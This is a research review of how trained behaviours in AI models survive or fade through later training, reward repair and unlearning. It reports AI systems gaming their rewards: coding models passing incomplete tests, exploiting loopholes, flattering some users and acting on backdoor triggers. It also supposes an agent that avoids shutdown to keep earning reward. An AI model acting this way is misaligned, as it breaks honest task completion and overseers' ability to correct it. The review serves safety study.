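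The confusion arises because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow from it. A common method of learning rewards assumes that each choice depends only on the reward already received. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns each situation's long-run value, apart from a constant, instead of its reward if people compare single steps and the comparisons link all the situations. When people compare longer sequences, it learns some mixture of the two.

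They use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means state, which has a reward of −1. There it can stay indefinitely or move on to the end state, which has a large reward M. From the end state it returns to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the means. Under the learned reward, cycling earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5. The best policy is therefore to stay there for ever, which has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward for the means above about 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of M, would have the same effect.

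Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the environment. The agent can visit the rewarding state only rarely, and it can visit a promising but unrewarding state without limit. They find both features in an experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge that Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2018. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

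Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might keep asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for one minute, without ever building up to the longer periods that would cure the patient and end the therapy. An AI system that earns reward for steps towards being shut down might avoid the final step to keep earning reward. Marklund and colleagues proved the severe result only for the three-state example, and they expect real rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires.

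In Turner's argument, an agent can come to value the means even when the reward is for the right thing. In the ladder example, the reward itself still favours the means, so the agent's behaviour is not vestigial. A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking how the reward function scores a situation in which the agent has the means but can no longer achieve the end. If the score is high, the reward needs correcting, and the behaviour would become vestigial only if it continued after the correction.

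## What makes an old behaviour fade

Later training often erases an old behaviour, even when nobody is trying to remove it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained a model on worked solutions until it wrote out its reasoning before every answer to a set of mathematics problems, up from 39% of answers. After twenty more updates on everyday instructions, it no longer did so unless prompted. The earlier derivation showed that a useless step can survive training that is neutral towards it, but a lot of training is not neutral. Training can discourage the behaviour directly or overwrite weights that the behaviour depends on, and weight decay can shrink those weights.

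### Direct pressure

Supervised fine-tuning often has the same effect as a deliberate penalty, even when the developer doesn't intend it, because making the text of its examples more probable makes everything else less probable. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its agent on written conversations in which nobody opens the page of current offers. In the one-weight model, each update lowers θ by p, the probability of opening the page. It takes two or three updates for p to fall from 83% to 50%, compared with 800 under a reward penalty of 0.01. After about 54 updates in total, p reaches 2%.

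In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (May 2026), Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang studied this kind of pressure on explicit reasoning. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning block. In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry answers with a complete, non-empty reasoning block fell to 0%. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a test of the answers alone would have missed the change.

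The models had not necessarily become worse at reasoning. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B still produced valid reasoning in 60% of its answers. It got 98% of those answers right, compared with 80% overall, although they may have been to easier questions.

To reduce the direct pressure, Twist and colleagues put an empty reasoning block in each example and excluded it from the training objective, so training no longer rewarded the models for leaving it empty. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B then kept much more of their reasoning on chemistry questions, which suggests that direct pressure had caused much of the loss. The other two models did not show the same clear gain. Llama-R1-8B kept valid reasoning in 62% of chemistry answers with this change and 71% without it. Olmo-3-7B's main failure was breaking off its reasoning partway, which the change did not fix.

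### Interference from new tasks

A behaviour can also fade when the new training is unrelated to it. Training on a new task may change weights that an old ability also uses, causing that ability to deteriorate. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of why later training erases some abilities more easily than others. They analyse a simple two-layer network in which several tasks share some features, while other features serve only one skill. If the network learns the skill by adjusting shared features, training on another task overwrites those adjustments. Features that only the skill uses receive no gradient from the other task, so they survive. In this network, these dedicated features form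 only if pre-training includes examples of the skill. If the skill is introduced only in fine-tuning, the network learns it through the shared features.

Their experiments are consistent with this account. They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, which for some models included texts about music. They then trained all the models on music texts until they stopped improving and predicted such texts about equally well. After training on a further 200 million tokens of chemistry texts, the models pre-trained partly on music had forgotten less of it. A behaviour's strength when its purpose lapses is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

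How much an old behaviour fades also depends on the method of later training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. For similar gains on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The best predictor of this forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured as a KL divergence. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

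Reinforcement learning changes a model less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning does because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Supervised training can also limit the change. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained an image classifier on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They measured abilities, not leftover habits, but the same reasoning suggests that a habit is more likely to survive later reinforcement learning than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

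### Penalties that protect old behaviour

A penalty on KL divergence from a reference model can also preserve a habit. In the earlier example, each offer of a discount code lowered reward by 0.01, and the best policy still made offers at a rate of about 38%. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for the best policy. Under that formula, each offer would have to lower reward by about 0.25 to bring the rate down to 5%.

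The penalty keeps the agent close to the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is useful. If the shop used a copy from before the promotion as the reference, and that copy offered codes in 2% of conversations, the same penalty would pull the agent back towards 2% even if offers cost nothing.

Elastic weight consolidation, a related method, penalises changes to each weight according to how much the old task depended on it. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this roughly amounts to limiting the KL divergence.

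### Weight decay

In AdamW, a widely used optimiser for language models, each update with weight decay is

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the strength of the decay and g is a step based on recent gradients. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ in language-model training. If a weight has no gradient to support it, g is zero and n updates leave (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of it. The weight therefore halves in about ln 2/(ηλ) updates.

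| Learning rate (λ = 0.1) | Updates to halve | Left after 1,000 updates | Left after 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | about 23,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 0.00001 | about 693,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

Weight decay can matter over a long pre-training run, but it does very little in a short fine-tuning run. Twist and colleagues started from the lower learning rate and made about 2,000 updates. Even with λ at 0.1, decay would have removed at most 0.2% of an unsupported weight, far too little to explain the loss of reasoning.

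*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates in which older updates fade exponentially. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that applying one fixed rate to every weight is a drawback when using this fading to forget selectively, and proposes learning a separate rate for each weight.

A behaviour may fade more slowly or more quickly than its weights shrink. In the one-weight model, halving θ from 6 to 3 lowers the probability of the behaviour only from 99.8% to 95%, and a model that always takes the more probable option would behave exactly as before. Normalisation layers can also cancel the effect of uniform shrinkage. But if a behaviour depends on the product of two weights in successive layers, that product halves in half the time each weight takes to halve. Most weights also serve other behaviours, so gradients from later training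 may rebuild them or change them in ways that disrupt the old behaviour.

In practice, models can forget much faster than weight decay alone would predict. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted test questions into the training data of language models and tracked how long the models kept their advantage on those questions. Stronger decay made the advantage disappear sooner, but it always disappeared faster than predicted, and models forgot even without decay. In OLMo-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, four exposures to the questions raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Another 25,000 training updates removed 87% of that gain.

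Forgetting also depended on fresh data. When a smaller model kept training on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage from memorised answers levelled off above zero. These experiments didn't test habits, which may fade at a different pace.

### The wash-out experiments

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) tests how well a trained disposition survives harmless further training, and calls its erosion "wash-out". The experiments started with two released versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer questions from a philosophy of impermanence. This training made the model much less likely to choose murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out of a system) in simulated scenarios. The original model did so in roughly 40% to 46% of runs.

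De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of a Qwen model. One had learned only from example answers, while the other had first gone through midtraining, an extra stage that used synthetic documents about the intended behaviour. They then fine-tuned both on general instructions with answers written by the original Qwen model. At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The choice of answers probably contributed to the losses, since training on the original model's answers makes a version behave more like the original.

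The order of training also mattered. Mixing 2,956 of Qwen's own answers with 9,963 philosophy examples from the start gave a murder rate of 5.4%. Models that trained on Qwen's answers only afterwards had rates between 35% and 48%, close to the original model's rate. These models came from a separate series of runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some of the models were trained through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Continuing to train the same adapter removed more of the disposition than training a new adapter or all the weights. Whether the disposition had originally been trained into an adapter or the full model made little difference. How much of it survived also depended on the kind of general prompts mixed into the original training. These comparisons also rest mostly on single runs.

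### Repeated solutions

Sheikh's September 2026 study found that repetition can make a trained behaviour fade more easily. Sheikh trained three copies of a nine-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems, with the same number of updates for each. The first copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, also about eight times each, but with a new solution each time. Each copy then went through further training unrelated to mathematics. The scores below are the percentages of test problems solved when Sheikh made the models reason first.

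| Later training | Repeated solutions | Solutions seen once | New solution each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| Instructions, 267 updates | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Instructions, 20 updates at triple the learning rate | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Puzzles with bare answers, 20 updates at triple the learning rate | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

The third copy was given as few problems as the first and lost nothing, so the repeated texts must have caused the first copy's loss. The effect recurred in other runs and models, although its size varied almost fivefold.

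The adapter may be part of the explanation. It changes the model through the product of two small matrices, so an update to one matrix has more effect when the other is large. Repetition had enlarged both matrices, and later updates moved the weights of the copy trained on repeated solutions 1.6 times as far as those of the copy that saw each solution once. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss in the longer stage. In the faster instruction stage, it raised the final score from 59.3% to only 86.4%. Replacing 6.25% of the new data with the original solutions raised it to 91.5%.

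Five updates of reasoning training after the faster instruction stage recovered most of the lost reasoning, closing 98% of the gap with the copy trained on each solution once. Suppressed reward hacking can also return quickly.

Whether repetition entrenches a behaviour or makes it fragile may depend on the kind of training that follows. Sheikh's results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose overtrained model changed less than usual in later reinforcement learning. But Sheikh used supervised learning for the later training and mostly continued training the same adapter.

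### Replaying old data

Simulations published by Brennan and colleagues in November 2026 show how strongly an old behaviour's survival can depend on keeping old data. Small neural networks learned to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct in 144 situations with different stakes. In 60 of these situations, the simulated human environment never rewarded breaking the rule. After about 139 encounters with each situation, the networks moved to an environment that rewarded only task completion.

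Among networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, those trained only on the newest observation broke the rule more than 97% of the time in the 60 situations after 3.5 new encounters with each. Those that kept replaying their whole history broke it 12% of the time after 21 encounters. Replay made an even bigger difference in networks trained by a policy-gradient method. After 10 encounters, those without replay always broke the rule, and those with full replay never did.

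The 12% is close to what simple counting predicts. A learner that starts with one imaginary outcome of each kind, then has 139 encounters that teach the rule and 21 that reward only the task, would break the rule with probability (1 + 21)/(2 + 139 + 21), or about 14%. It would need 139 task-only encounters to reach 50%, but occasional violations would begin much sooner. After 100 encounters that teach the rule, such a learner will probably break it at least once within 12 task-only encounters.

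Brennan and colleagues also reversed the order, which is closer to a vestigial behaviour. Networks first earned reward only for completing the task, meeting each situation about 14 times, and then spent 20,000 rounds in the human environment. At the end, the prediction networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time. Without replay, the rate fell below 10% within about 30 rounds. Replay thus preserves obsolete behaviour as well as good behaviour. As with the shop's replay buffer, though, the old rewards were still in the training data, so training had never fully stopped reinforcing the behaviour. The networks were also tiny, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way.

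### Conditions for survival and fading

A developer can use these conditions to judge whether an old behaviour is likely to outlast a planned round of training.

| Condition | Likely effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the behaviour appeared in pre-training | Survival | Less forgetting from the same starting performance (Feng and colleagues) |
| Midtraining came before the example answers | Survival | 39% of the improvement lost, against 88% (de la Fuente and Conmy) |
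| Later training stays close to the model's existing answers | Survival | Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning (Shenfeld and colleagues) |
| Later training replays old data | Survival | 12% violations, against over 97% without replay (Brennan and colleagues) |
| New examples leave the behaviour out | Fading | Valid reasoning falls to 0% in two models (Twist and colleagues) |
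| Training continues for a long time on fresh data | Fading | 87% of a memorised advantage gone after 25,000 updates (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*) |
| The learning rate is high and the behaviour came from repeated texts | Fading | An extra loss of 36 points at triple the rate, against 10 to 13 at the ordinary rate (Sheikh) |

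## What remains after a faulty reward is corrected

When a developer repairs a faulty reward, behaviour that exploited the fault starts to lower the agent's reward. Further training should therefore remove it much faster than it removes a merely useless step. In June 2026, Beigi and colleagues reported a case where this happened, and the behaviour came back quickly once they restored the fault.

### From exploit to repair and back

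Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on programming problems, with rewards based on an incomplete set of tests. A complete set, which was not used in training, showed whether the programs worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and at most 0.1 on the complete ones.

The model first got better at the actual task, and its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100. That rate then fell to 12% while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. Sustained hacking, meaning a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The hacking rate eventually levelled off near 65%.

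At about step 180, when 40% of attempts were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling them of any change. They based one copy's reward on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. After 80 steps they switched this copy back to the incomplete tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

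The repair clearly reduced the hacking. The remaining 3% hacking rate would be vestigial only if a model trained on the complete tests throughout hacked less often. The fast return of hacking is a separate finding with at least two explanations.

### Retained knowledge or a retained disposition

Beigi and colleagues favour the explanation that the model kept an ability it had acquired under the faulty reward. Their main evidence is a score that stayed high while hacking fell. They describe the score as a measure of something the model has internalised, but they obtained it by asking questions, not by reading the network's activity.

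The evaluation used a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones. The model answered three questions about each program: whether the program solves the task, whether a limited checker would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass such a checker despite failing the task. Two other language models marked each answer from 0 to 5. The score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

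| Reward after step 180 | Hacking | Score from the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tests | levels off near 65% | 0.78 |
| Complete tests | 3% | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% | about 0.15 |

The model typically scores about 0.15 before it learns to hack. So training with the correct reward removed the hacking but barely changed the score, while training with random reward removed most of both.

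The high score is good evidence that the model retained its knowledge, since it could still explain how a program would fool a weak checker. But a competent code reviewer could do the same, and the third question more or less prompts this explanation. The marking scheme also rewards clear and specific answers without checking them against test results, so a confident mistake about whether a program works could earn a high mark.

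A disposition would have to show in the model's behaviour. During the original run, the score predicted later hacking. Among checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, and those with low scores 5%. However, the faulty reward was still in force, so this shows that a model with the knowledge soon uses it when hacking is rewarded. Across models, a higher score does not always mean more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked in 48% of attempts, less than the other instruction-tuned models.

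Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the network's activity that corresponded to high marks on the three questions. Removing these directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy (61% before, 59% after). This suggests that the model uses the knowledge when it hacks. Removing the directions from the corrected copy and then restoring the faulty reward would be more informative here. If hacking still returned in about 22 steps, the retained knowledge would not explain the fast relearning.

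With random reward, hacking fell from 40% to between 4% and 7% in about 70 steps. This is puzzling because, according to the earlier derivation, a reward unrelated to a behaviour should leave its frequency unchanged apart from drift, and the fall was much larger than chance produces in the one-weight model. A penalty for departing from the starting model could have pulled both hacking and the score back towards that model's levels. Noisy updates may also have damaged the model, although its score did not fall below the usual starting level.

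### A head start from a small remainder

The other, simpler explanation for the fast return is that the corrected copy still hacked 3% of the time, so training had some hacking to reinforce as soon as the faulty reward came back.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this feedback for a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. It tracks the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Two terms determine how fast this share grows. The first is proportional to the share itself, because wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are among accepted answers. The second depends on whether learning to give correct answers also favours the wrong ones, and it can slow the growth or reverse it.

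We can estimate the size of the head start with the one-weight model. If hacking earns a constant Δ more reward, raising the hacking rate from 3% to 25% takes about 34/Δ updates. Starting from 0.4%, it takes about 255/Δ, or 7.4 times as many. The measured ratio, 164 steps to 22, is 7.5. If the model originally hacked in about 0.4% of its attempts, the remaining 3% could therefore account for the whole speed-up. This is only a rough check, because the advantage of hacking was not constant in the real run and the first 164 steps included discovering the exploits.

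The random-reward copy could help to decide between the explanations. Its answers to the questions suggested that it had lost the knowledge, but its rate of apparent hacks was slightly higher than the corrected copy's. When the faulty reward returns, it should relearn at least as quickly as the corrected copy if the remainder matters most, and much more slowly if the knowledge does. Beigi and colleagues restored the faulty reward only for the copy trained on the complete tests.

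A small remainder of hacking grows in some models but not in others. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Two of eight models that had never seen the solutions also learned to hack, though their real performance only stalled.

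Task difficulty also affects whether a model returns to cheating. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a coding model tried to cheat from the first step, mostly failed, and turned to solving the problems properly. When it could not earn enough reward that way, it went back to cheating with a different, more successful method. A corrected model may therefore seem fixed on problems it can solve but return to an exploit on harder ones, if the exploit earns reward again. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, the corrected model still failed to produce a fully working program in about half of its attempts.

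### Repairs that leave another fault

Cheating that continues after a repair may exploit a different loophole. Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three known types of exploit. Sixty steps later, the type they had left open accounted for 49% to 61% of attempts and 85% to 91% of hacks, depending on which type it was.

Learned reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, are especially hard to repair completely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained one using examples of the tricks a model had already used to raise its score. When a model was trained against the new reward model, the scores it gave again kept rising while scores on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, and most of the tricks were new. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found much the same in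 simulated systems of regulation. They added a rule against each loophole the model discovered, and the model moved on to subtler ones.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, once another round of repair to the reward no longer changes the best policy, that policy does at least as well on the true reward as a trusted reference policy. The theorem concerns the best policy for the repaired reward, so it doesn't establish how long a trained network will take to stop following its old policy.

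The developer also has to find out whether any fault is left, but cannot tell this from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of answers and the checker's verdicts looks the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong, so someone has to audit a sample of the accepted answers by other means. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend even though the checker stayed faulty.

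### Misconduct that remains in some contexts

The corrected copy in the coding study trained on the same kind of task in which it had learned to hack. But developers often correct a model in one setting and use it in another. Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports one such case. Its models had learned to exploit rewards during realistic training and had begun to misbehave in other ways as well.

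Anthropic then gave the models safety training based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct disappeared on chat-like tests but persisted on agentic ones, where the model carries out a task instead of answering a question. Up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests, though the typical one may have shown less.

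The new training taught the models to behave well in chats but had little direct bearing on their conduct elsewhere, and it did not correct the reward that had taught them to hack. More varied safety training did succeed in the same study, as did inoculation prompting, which openly permits the unwanted behaviour during training (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). The 70% therefore seems to reflect what the safety training covered rather than a limit on what training can correct. The original effect also varies between models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) attempted to reproduce it with openly released models and found the wider misconduct only in some cases.

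A small extension of the one-weight model shows how correcting a behaviour in one context can leave it in another. Suppose the shop's agent offers a discount code with probability σ(a) in most conversations and σ(a + b) in those that mention the promotion by name. If a is 0 and b is 3 when the promotion ends, the rates are 50% and 95%. The shop then trains the agent on ordinary conversations until a has fallen to −5. The agent now offers codes in 0.7% of ordinary conversations but in 12% of those that mention the promotion. The training lowered both rates because both depend on a, but it did not change b.

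Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division. In their view, fine-tuning on bad examples changes the model's general tendencies and also teaches it specific tendencies tied to features of those examples, and later training can remove the general changes without fully removing the specific ones. Their experiment with 10,000 examples of good conversation, described earlier, fits this account, but few bad answers remained. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three copies of the model, or 2,400 answers per condition, so the 0.41% rate of bad answers amounts to about ten, mostly to two of the questions. In earlier work, models newly trained on insecure code gave bad answers about 65% of the time when the prompt resembled that code. The tests differ in detail, but the correction evidently removed nearly all of the effect even in the context where it was strongest.

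The larger figures come from models that never went through a separate correction. One was GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were bad when the question had a similar educational framing. The figure for GPT-4o after the same training was only 0.3%. Control models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers with either kind of prompt. In another experiment, models trained on a mixture of good recipes and harmful fish recipes gave no bad answers to general questions that didn't mention the sea. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave bad answers to three sea-themed versions of these questions between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time.

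The behaviour can also depend on who is using the model. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom gave better ratings to advice that suited their short-term wishes. Models learned to give harmful or flattering answers to these users more than to the others, and could recognise them from their writing style or a description. A developer who corrected such a model and then tested it only with cautious users could miss any harmful or flattering answers that remained.

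In the best-known study of behaviour that persists in a narrow context, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to misbehave after a particular trigger and found that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that ordinary training data can create similar triggers by accident. They cite a 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues, which found that triggers for switching language work largely through parts of the network that already handle language choice.

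### Corrections that held

In other experiments, misbehaviour was easy to correct. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made models misbehave by training them on bad answers from one of 12 categories, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. They then trained each model on good answers from a single category and tested it on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. Good answers from almost any category brought the rate of misbehaviour close to zero, whichever category of bad answers had caused it.

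This is a stronger result than a clean score on a few standard questions, because the prompts included the kinds of task on which the models had learned to misbehave. It does not contradict Anthropic's finding, since the prompts asked only for written answers, not for tasks carried out with tools. It also does not show how quickly the misconduct would return if the bad training resumed.

Internal measurements suggest that such a correction can be less complete than it looks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked a "toxic persona" feature in the network's activity that was closely connected with misconduct in a model trained on insecure code. Further training on good health advice reduced the feature's activity, but not to its original level. This does not by itself show whether the remaining difference affects behaviour, and the same is true of the high score in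 the coding study.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a corrected model can be made to misbehave again. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The correction seemed strong at first, because about 40 safe examples restored good behaviour and the second round of risky advice had hardly any effect.

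However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to match, the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. The apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length. A model that has learned to write long, careful answers may give fewer bad ones for reasons unrelated to its tendency to take risks, and a few more short examples could reverse that improvement.

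## Unlearning: erased or only suppressed

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Most methods can change the model's outputs, but it is much harder to establish whether they also remove what produced those outputs. Anything that remains may come back in later training, as the coding model's reward hacking did.

### The ideal and its cost

Ideally, no test could distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the target. For a vestigial behaviour, that retrained model is the control model the definition already requires. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the ideal for a single fact. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if the mutual information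 I(U(θ); Y) is zero, which means nobody could work out from the weights which answer the model had learned.

Retraining without the examples that taught the target guarantees this, but the developer must first find them all, and repeating the pre-training of a large model is usually too expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, consider such filtering impractical at the necessary scale. Reinforcement learning makes retraining harder still because an agent's attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones, so changing one early reward changes the data for the rest of the run.

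Dropping the data partway through training is not the same as retraining without it either. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, found that the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, kept a trace of a discarded data source, which later updates added to the weights.

Exact unlearning takes less computation for small problems. In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) prove that a suitable learner can remove one user's data with an expected ρ√(ln T) times the computation of retraining, where T is the number of episodes and ρ limits how much one user can affect the learner's output. With a million episodes and a ρ of 0.05, that is about 19%. A smaller ρ reduces the computation needed for removal, but the agent loses more reward while it learns. Their algorithm needs a table of every situation and action,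 so it can't be used for language models.

### What the training objectives do

The simplest approximate method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text of a "forget set" less probable. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on a "retain set" to protect other abilities, and minimise

−L(forget) + α L(retain)

where L is the average negative log-probability of the text and α sets the weight of the second term.

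L(forget) has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the model even after the behaviour has become rare. Suppose the shop applies gradient ascent alone to conversations in which its agent offered a discount code, and the offer rate starts at 40%. In the one-weight model, each update lowers θ by 1 − p, so the steps get larger as offers become rarer. The rate falls to 1% after about five updates and to one in 20 billion after 24. In a real network, such large changes can damage other behaviours.

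Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to limit these changes. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π is the current model's probability of the unwanted answer, π₀ is the original model's, and β is a positive constant. This quantity cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β), a factor that starts at 1 and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. With β = 1, the shop's agent takes about 24 updates to reach 1% and about 206 to reach 0.1%, so the weights gradually stop moving. Neither method specifies what the model should write instead of the old answer.

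Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the network's internal activity. At a chosen layer, it minimises

‖h − cu‖² on the forget set + α‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

where h is the layer's activity, h₀ is its activity in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. When the unwanted topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the answer becomes uninformative. But this objective depends only on what happens up to the chosen layer, so its gradient is zero for every weight after it. Whatever those weights contributed to the old answer is still there.

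Other methods may leave the early layers mostly unchanged. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, internal activity was nearly the same as before in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only towards the output. For robot policies, *VLA-Forget* (2026) adds a third term to the forget and retain objectives. This term favours a large change in the output on forgotten examples, which should make recovery harder.

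### Tests for what remains

If a probe can read the supposedly forgotten answer from a model's internal activity, the model still holds some of the information. A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because weights can hold information that doesn't show in the activity for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that probes recover little from RMU models, yet people can still extract the information with carefully designed prompts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that even rewording a question or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold.

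Brief fine-tuning is a stronger test. Deeb and Roger took sets of independent facts, unlearned them all from Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Because the facts were independent, the retraining could not teach the missing answers, so any that returned must still have been in the weights. For facts from pre-training, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This was true of RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers, at settings that lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

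The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the test was multiple-choice and guessing alone would score 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, subtracting 25 points from each shows that the unlearned model kept about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. RMU again left most of it recoverable.

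Training on harmless data can also bring forgotten material back. Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of a model's earlier performance by training it on unrelated text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues investigated which harmless data have this effect. They took a model fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn the facts about ten of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about those ten or on questions asking for the names of different authors.

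The questions about different authors revived the forgotten names much better. After 50 updates of gradient ascent, the other facts about the ten authors revived nothing, although they mentioned the authors by name. Questions with the right form restored names within a few updates. Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. They made revival harder by rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning. For knowledge that came from fine-tuning, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which an update on one text can raise the probability of a suppressed answer if the two depend on the network's weights in similar ways.

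Relearning speed is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger objected that fast relearning means little unless we know how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it. More recent studies include this baseline. For example, *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which concerns networks that store facts as links between entities, applies the same fine-tuning to a retrained model and the unlearned one.

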